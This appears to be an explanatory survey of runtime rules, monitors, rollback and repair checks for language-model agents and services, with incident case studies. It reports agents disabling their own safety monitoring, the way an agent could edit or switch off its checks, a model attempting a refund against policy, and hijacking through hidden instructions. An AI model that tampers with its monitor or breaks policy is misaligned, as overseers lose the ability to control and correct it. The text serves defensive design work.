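A program can compute a shield for a car because a model lists the states the car can be in and the actions it can take. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent. The agent's surroundings may include a mailbox, a company database and the open internet. Its actions are text, such as a command or a Python program, and two programs that delete the same file may share almost no words. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so a monitor that detects the mistake afterwards is too late.

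A monitor can check each tool call against human-written rules before the call runs. This is easier if the agent can take only a few types of action. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing online services, the agent can propose only seven types of action, fewer than most agents need, and a separate program validates each proposed action before it runs.

### A rule for money transfers

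Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has three parts:

- The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule. It can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task.
- The *condition* consists of yes-or-no tests, all of which must come out true. Each test is a short function that a developer or a language model has to write.
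- The *response* can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider.

One rule requires the agent to ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a verified family member. For example, a user might tell the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son.

1. The language model writes a call to the transfer tool, with the recipient and the amount.
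2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the tool receives it. The call is a transfer, so it triggers the rule.
3. AgentSpec runs the test for family members. Bob passes, so the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead without a question.
4. If the model has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, the condition is true. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user, who can approve the transfer or cancel it.

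The rule is only as good as the test in the third step. A function that checks for the name "Bob" in a list of relatives would allow both transfers, but one that compares account numbers would distinguish the two Bobs.

### Tests on code, household and driving agents

For an agent that writes and runs Python, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules, one for each category of risk in a published test set. They gave the agent 30 risky instructions from each category. It tried to run code 422 times, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper reports more than 90 percent, which fits the data only if we leave out two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the intended bug. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, code that leaks secrets through side channels, where AgentSpec flagged 3 of 25 programs. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs, about one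 in six, to be harmless.

The second agent controls a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. It stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things allowed to get wet, such as houseplants.

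The third system, the driving software Apollo, does not use a language model. In eight scenarios where it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck, the rules led to correct behaviour in every run. One rule makes the car keep larger distances when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead.

Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the household or code agent. The checking time doesn't include the time a user takes to answer or a model takes to reconsider.

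These tests cover dangers the rules were written for. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried AgentSpec on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, using rules they wrote themselves. With openly available models, conformance to company policy averaged 38 percent without safeguards and 82 percent with AgentSpec.

Their own system, Agent-C, reached 100 percent. It handles rules about the order of actions and about data stored in the tools. For each proposed call, a solver checks whether the run could still obey every rule with that call added. If not, the model has to write a different call. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, but tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. Agent-C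 looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund. Agent-C never passes on a call that breaks a formal rule, so its score is perfect as long as the formal rules match the written policy.

### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write them. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving failures. The household results are unclear because Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56 percent of the dangerous cases but give a recall of only 70.96 percent. The two figures should match, since recall normally means the share of dangerous cases caught.

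Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One that protected configuration files recognised only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant, and another rule made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

### Proving a rule correct before using it

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to catch such mistakes before the agent starts work:

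1. A user describes the rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes formal conditions that the function must meet.
3. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and runs automatically generated tests.
4. A verification program tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

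The proof has the form

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds before the function $p$ runs, $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. For the money transfer, $C_{\text{post}}$ could be that $p$ returns "allow" only if the recipient's account is on the family list or the user has approved the payment.

The proof doesn't cover the step during operation in which a language model reads the agent's output and extracts the recipient and the amount, and the model may extract them wrongly. This extra model call also takes time and costs money. A person also has to check the formal conditions, because a function can be proved to meet the wrong ones.

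Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attempts to hijack agents, for example through instructions hidden in the data they read. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52 percent of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. But the success rate had already fallen to zero after the clarifications and ordinary tests, so this benchmark doesn't show what the proof added.

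The choice of response made a large difference:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and let the agent make a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that only receives a warning may still take the forbidden action, and one that is only blocked often can't find another way to finish its task.

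### Predicting a violation

A rule that reacts to the next action may come too late to prevent a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door to fetch a parcel are each harmless, but together they can lead the robot to break the rule. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate how likely this is.

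It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often one situation follows another. The probability $p(s)$ of staying safe from situation $s$ is then

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, p(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the estimated probability that $s'$ comes next, and $p$ is 0 for a violation and 1 for a safe end.

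Suppose that with the stove on, a robot in the kitchen turns it off 70 percent of the time and leaves the room 30 percent of the time. Once outside, it returns in time in 60 percent of cases. The equations are

$$p_{\text{in}} = 0.7 + 0.3\,p_{\text{out}}, \qquad p_{\text{out}} = 0.6\,p_{\text{in}},$$

which gives $p_{\text{in}} \approx 0.85$ and $p_{\text{out}} \approx 0.51$. A monitor that intervenes below 0.7 acts as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, long before the ten minutes are up. With a threshold of 0.9, it already intervenes while the robot is standing at the stove.

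The household tests show what this caution costs:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. Warning the agent was a better compromise.

On Apollo, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms in the safe test runs, and warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. The paper also reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but these have little practical value because they came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

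Looking up a stored probability took less than 50 milliseconds for the household robot, and the driving monitor needed about 100 milliseconds. Collecting enough data is the greater burden. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task, but they calculate that a formal guarantee for the household models would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The method also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past.

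### Undoing a repair with Stratus

If a harmful action gets past the rules, the system may still be able to reverse it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built the service-repair agent Stratus on the principle that a repair must not leave the service in a worse state than before. They measure how bad a state $s$ is by

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are weights. A repair then goes as follows:

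1. Stratus locks the service so that none of its other agents can change it, and records the current state and its severity.
2. It carries out up to 20 commands. Before each change, it saves the old state of the affected part on a stack.
3. It measures the severity again. If this hasn't risen, Stratus keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent goes back through the stack and restores the saved states, latest first.

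In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while programs are down, then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. When the upgrade instead installs a faulty version, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and Stratus restores the state with severity 15. Users still get worse service until the undo finishes, because the guarantee covers only the state after each repair.

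Using GPT-4o, Stratus repaired 9 of 13 test failures when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It repaired only 2 with a single attempt, and 3 when it could retry without undoing the previous attempt. A failed repair evidently made the next one harder, although 13 problems are a small sample. The average time rose from 73 seconds with a single attempt to 812 seconds with undo and retry. A review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), notes that the evidence for methods such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from software repositories and testbeds.

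The severity measure also misses some damage. If a repair makes an online shop charge the wrong prices without triggering an alert, Stratus keeps it.

### Actions that have no undo

Stratus refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This works for files and settings inside the service, but many agents also act on the outside world.

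*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effects of actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can reverse a changed setting by restoring the old value. It can compensate for a mistaken charge with a refund, though the customer may have been short of money in the meantime. It can neither reverse nor compensate for sending a password to a stranger. A rule for irreversible actions has to block them, delay them or require a person's approval beforehand.

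Even a reversible action causes trouble if the agent doesn't know whether it happened. Suppose a payment service charges a customer $1,200 but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. Sah and colleagues simulated lost confirmations in 12 business tasks. With two small open models, plain retrying caused duplicate effects in 53 percent of trials. With the more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate was 66 percent.

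The remedy was to change the services rather than the model. Each request carries a key calculated from the task and the details of the call, and the service ignores a second request with the same key. When all 12 services did this, the commercial models recovered in 97 percent of the trials they could complete without a fault, and there were no duplicates. The method assumes that nobody wants two identical payments within one task.

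Keys did not help when a fault interrupted an operation halfway. In four multi-stage tasks, retrying with or without keys never led to a full recovery. Checking the state of the service before retrying worked in one of the four. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see the half-finished state or had no permitted way to clean it up.

### What rules miss

A program can easily test whether a payment exceeds $1,000, but it has more difficulty testing whether a refund is fair or an email is tactless. Another language model can judge these things, but it makes mistakes. Kamath and colleagues tested a model that judged each action against the written policy, and it achieved 74 percent conformance, less than AgentSpec's fixed rules did. Miculicich and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 40 percent of their tasks, compared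 with 63 percent under VeriGuard.

A series of steps can also cause harm even when each step is allowed. For example, a limit of $1,000 per transfer doesn't prevent ten transfers of $900. AgentSpec's conditions can take the whole run into account, so a developer could write a rule about the daily total, but only if they anticipate the problem. With ProbGuard, developers don't have to list every dangerous sequence, but someone must still define the unsafe outcome.

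AgentSpec allows any action that no rule forbids. The opposite policy is to forbid everything that isn't on a list, as the household rule does with pouring. An unforeseen action then leads to a false alarm instead of an accident, which is usually less harmful, but a user who has to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

Finally, an agent may be able to change its own monitor. AgentSpec runs inside the software that operates the agent. If the agent can edit files or run commands with the same permissions as that software, it could switch off the checks or alter the rules, including any rule against tampering. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Operators can reduce this risk by running the monitor under a separate account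 that the agent cannot access, and by requiring a person to approve changes to the rules. The tools should also reject any call that the monitor hasn't approved, so that disabling the monitor stops the agent from acting.

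## Deciding whether to repair, and checking the repair

After an alarm, a system can repair the error and continue, stop safely, or hand the problem to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm an interruption and a wrong result would each cause. A person can judge cases that no rule covers, but the system has to stay safe while it waits for an answer.

### When a repair is worth the risk

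Suppose a program has just crashed. A repair lets it continue correctly with probability $c$ and wrongly with probability $w$. In all other cases the program stops, as it would have done anyway. If a stop costs $S$, a wrong continuation costs $W$ and a correct one costs nothing, the average cost with the repair is

$$wW + (1 - c - w)\,S.$$

Without the repair the cost is $S$, so the repair pays only if

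$$W < \frac{c + w}{w}\,S.$$

The fraction is the number of stops that the repair avoids for each wrong result it produces.

Both probabilities can be estimated from HealBench, the collection of crashes from real Python projects. In the best setting that Tan and colleagues tested, Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, programs continued correctly after 28.68 percent of the errors and incorrectly after 9.43 percent. The limit is $(28.68 + 9.43)/9.43 \approx 4.0$, so repairing is better than stopping as long as a wrong result does less than about four times as much harm as a stop. For Healer with the same model, the shares are 16.98 and 12.45 percent, and the limit is about 2.4.

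If a stop costs \$1,000 and a wrong result \$3,000, the average cost per crash is about \$902 with Codex and \$1,079 with Healer. Codex is slightly better than letting the program stop, and Healer is worse. Calling an engineer would be better than using either tool if the engineer's time and the wait together cost less than \$902 and the engineer nearly always repaired the fault correctly.

The calculation assumes that a correct repair is free. In the example, Codex saves only \$98 per crash, so a repair attempt that costs more than that isn't worthwhile. The model's fees averaged an estimated \$0.34 per error, but other users may also have to wait while the program is paused.

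It also assumes that every correct run counts as a continued one, so that subtracting the two published rates gives $w$. HealBench does count runs this way. The assumption that a failed repair is no worse than an ordinary stop is more doubtful, because the failed healing code may already have deleted a file, for example.

Finally, a run that passes its test may still have done damage. HealGuard's checks flagged 14 of the 76 runs in which Codex's repair passed the test. If all 14 were harmful, the limit would fall from 4.0 to 2.6. Many of the flags are probably false alarms, so the true limit should lie between these values. The rates also differ greatly from project to project, so an operator would have to measure them on their own program.

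### What false alarms change

A crash leaves no doubt that something went wrong, but other alarms can be false. Let $q$ be the share of alarms that are genuine, $G$ the average gain from repairing a genuine error, and $H$ the average harm from "repairing" a run that was correct. Compared with ignoring the alarm, a repair pays only if

$$qG > (1 - q)H.$$

Suppose a repair gains \$98 when the alarm is genuine, as in the example, but turns one correct run in ten into a wrong one, so that the average harm per false alarm is \$300. Repairing after every alarm then does more good than harm only if at least 75 percent of the alarms are genuine. For the Python documentation rules that Shen and colleagues tested, the figure was only 54 percent, leaving out the unclear cases.

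At 54 percent, repairing after every alarm would cost about \$625 on average, and stopping every time would cost \$1,000. Ignoring the alarms would be cheapest, at \$540, but only because a genuine error in the example ends in an ordinary crash. If it could end in a wrong payment, ignoring it might be the most expensive choice. A monitor with many false alarms is therefore best paired with an inexpensive response such as a microreboot.

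### Testing a repair while the system runs

An obvious first test is to replay the input that failed. One success is strong evidence that a deterministic defect has been repaired, but weak evidence for a transient one. An operation that fails one time in ten has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on the next attempt even without a repair, and the chance of it succeeding every time by luck falls below 5 percent only after 29 attempts. The replay also must not repeat outside effects, such as charging a customer.

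Retesting the failed input does not detect regressions, so the operator can also run a repaired copy beside the old version, send both the same ordinary requests and compare the answers. Users receive only the old version's answers, and the copy has no access to real payments or mail. When the answers differ, someone still has to decide which is right.

A copy never matches the live system exactly, so the next step is to give the repair a small share of real traffic. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites through a worldwide network, releases new software this way. As Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains, a new version first handles traffic from employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. The team responsible must specify beforehand which measurements indicate success and how long to wait at each stage. If a stage fails,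 the system automatically returns to the previous version.

A trial of the repair on a small share of requests must run long enough to reveal rare errors. If the repair breaks one request in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes half an hour at 1,000 requests a minute. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if a monitor detects it.

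The operator also needs a way to undo the repair. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance, and identifying any irreversible effects before switching the change on. If the new version has changed stored data into a form that the old one can't read, the operator may need to restore a saved copy of the data as well as the old code or settings.

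### Replacing a function while it runs

Another problem with patching a running program is that some tasks may be in the middle of the function that the patch replaces. *Livepatch*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how Linux handles this when it patches its kernel, the core of the operating system, without a restart.

Many patches only add a missing check, like the comparison in the web server, and behave the same otherwise. The kernel could switch to such a function at any time. Other patches change several functions that depend on one another. Suppose one function writes a length in bytes into a temporary record and another reads it, and a patch changes both to count entries instead. A task that wrote 800 bytes with the old function and read the record with the new one would assume 800 entries. Each task must therefore use either all the old functions or all the new ones, and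 change over only when it is safe:

1. The kernel redirects calls at the very start of each old function, before the function has changed anything. Tasks that have switched go to the new version, and the others continue with the old one.
2. The kernel examines the stack of each sleeping task, which lists the functions the task has entered but not finished. If none of the affected functions is on it, the task switches.
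3. A task that fails this test can switch when it leaves the kernel and returns to its own program, since it has then finished all its kernel functions.
4. Idle tasks never leave the kernel, so they switch at a fixed point in their waiting loop.

The transition usually takes a few seconds, but a single task that sleeps inside an affected function can delay it indefinitely. Every 15 seconds, the kernel prompts the remaining tasks to switch. An administrator can cancel the patch, and the tasks that have already switched then switch back by the same process. An administrator can also force the last tasks to switch, but this is risky. The kernel can no longer safely remove the patch afterwards, and the documentation advises planning a restart.

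These precautions make it safe to switch the code, but they don't show that the new code is correct or repair data that the old function has already damaged. Tasks switch one by one, so the old and new functions run side by side for a while. A patch that changes the meaning of data shared between tasks therefore needs further precautions.

### Checking a recovery plan before it runs

For an online service, a repair is often a plan such as "restart the payment program". A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct plan. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 302 planted failures in a demonstration shop. The strongest language models named the faulty program in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of cases but chose a valid recovery action in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when they identified both the program and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0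 percent of their actions were invalid. A typical mistake was to restart a program when the fault was in the rule that directs traffic to it. In a live replay of the failures, one model's plans were valid and restored the service in 146 of the 302 cases.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, try each action on a simulated copy first. Their system, GuardedAct, lets a language model choose among five kinds of action. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and simulates the next minute. GuardedAct then estimates the damage $B$ by adding up how long each connected program would be slow or faulty, with more weight on busy programs. The score for an action is

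$$1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r),$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest damage among the actions considered for this incident and $r$ is how easily people can reverse that kind of action. The system carries out the action if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. For example, a restart has $r = 0.1$. If it would do half the maximum damage, it scores 0.55 and goes to a person. Redirecting traffic, with $r = 0.3$, would score 0.65 for the same damage and run automatically.

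Cai and colleagues planted five types of fault, 100 times each, in a test service:

| Method | Service recovered | Healthy programs harmed | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

More than half of the improvement came from limiting the kinds of action before any simulation. The rest required people to review about a third of the actions. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut harm from 12 percent to below 2 percent, but it also reduced recovery from 94 to 65 percent and raised the share of actions sent to people for review from 5 to 80 percent.

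Returning to an earlier configuration has $r = 0.9$, so the formula always scores it at least 0.9 and it runs automatically, however much damage the simulation predicts. The simulation can also miss damage if its map of the connections between programs is incomplete. An action that targets the wrong program still runs if it looks harmless.

The simulator can be a trained network. *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes PASE, a system that uses such a network to predict how each step of a plan would affect the service, and carries out the plan only if the predicted result is good enough. Its safety score was 0.89 with this check and 0.58 without it. The evidence is rough, since two versions without the check had quite different recovery times, 76.5 and 97.8 seconds. A network trained on past incidents may also predict badly for a new kind of fault, which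 is when the check matters most.

Some operators already let automated systems repair live equipment. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes one in Microsoft's Azure network. Before a repair, the system saves the device's configuration, checks that other devices can take over, and blocks any action that could affect too many customers. Afterwards it monitors for regressions and restores the saved configuration if the device's condition worsens. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often, later repairs of that kind require approval.

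Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90 percent of well-understood incidents on its own, and that fewer than 5 percent of its repairs were unnecessary, none of which visibly affected customers. But Malik gives rounded figures, omits the number of incidents, and compares the system with the earlier manual process. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 other research and industrial systems based on language models. Only two could change a service, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm.

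### Knight Capital, 2012

A rollback can make a failure worse. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight lost more than \$460 million through a 45-minute software error.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code used the same flag (a yes-or-no marker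 on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had the count. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. New orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. The SEC gives only the total loss, so it's unclear how much of it the rollback caused.

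The staff had restored the old code but not the conditions that had made it safe. If they had removed the new code from one server first and watched the orders it sent out, they would have seen the mistake while six servers still worked. A monitor could have stopped both the original error and the failed correction by checking that the router never bought or sold more shares than the customer had ordered. The SEC faults Knight for having no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. It also notes that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and that staff did not act on 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg that they received before the market opened.

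### Cloudflare, 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its firewall needed to inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. Engineers introduced the larger limit gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so they turned the tool off with a *killswitch*, a mechanism for quickly disabling firewall rules. This second change reached every server within seconds.

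The rule they disabled was of a type that runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped it, but later code still tried to read the other set's results, which didn't exist. Every request to an affected website on the older of Cloudflare's two systems then ended in an error. The affected customers accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts came within three minutes, but the engineers needed another 21 minutes to reverse the change, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

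The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked in earlier incidents. But nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type, and the defect had been in the code for years. One trial on a copy of the system would have revealed the defect, as would a gradual rollout. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of the servers, the change would have affected roughly 0.28 percent of the traffic before an automatic rollback.

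An urgent fix takes longer to reach everyone with a gradual rollout, but Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network instantly. In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had extended gradual rollouts to most configuration changes. Its teams have also decided in advance what each service should do when it can't use a new configuration. Where possible, the service keeps the last configuration that worked. Otherwise it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, whichever does less harm.

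Safety work can also cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change that automated a risky manual task as part of this programme.

### A checklist for claimed repairs

Anyone assessing a runtime repair can ask the following:

1. How many runs ended with a correct result? "It kept running" is not a measure of success, because a program that reads every price as zero also keeps running.
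2. What would have happened without the repair? The comparison should include a plain retry and a restart.
3. What did the repair break? The test should cover inputs that worked before, as well as files, payments and other effects outside the program's output.
4. What does the repair do after a false alarm, and how often does that happen?
5. Were the errors new to the system, or did its developers choose them? Success on planted faults doesn't show how the repair will do on those that occur in operation.
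6. How many cases did people resolve? A system can reach a high success rate by handing over everything difficult.
7. Has anyone tested the way back, with the data and requests that the system has now rather than those it had before the repair?
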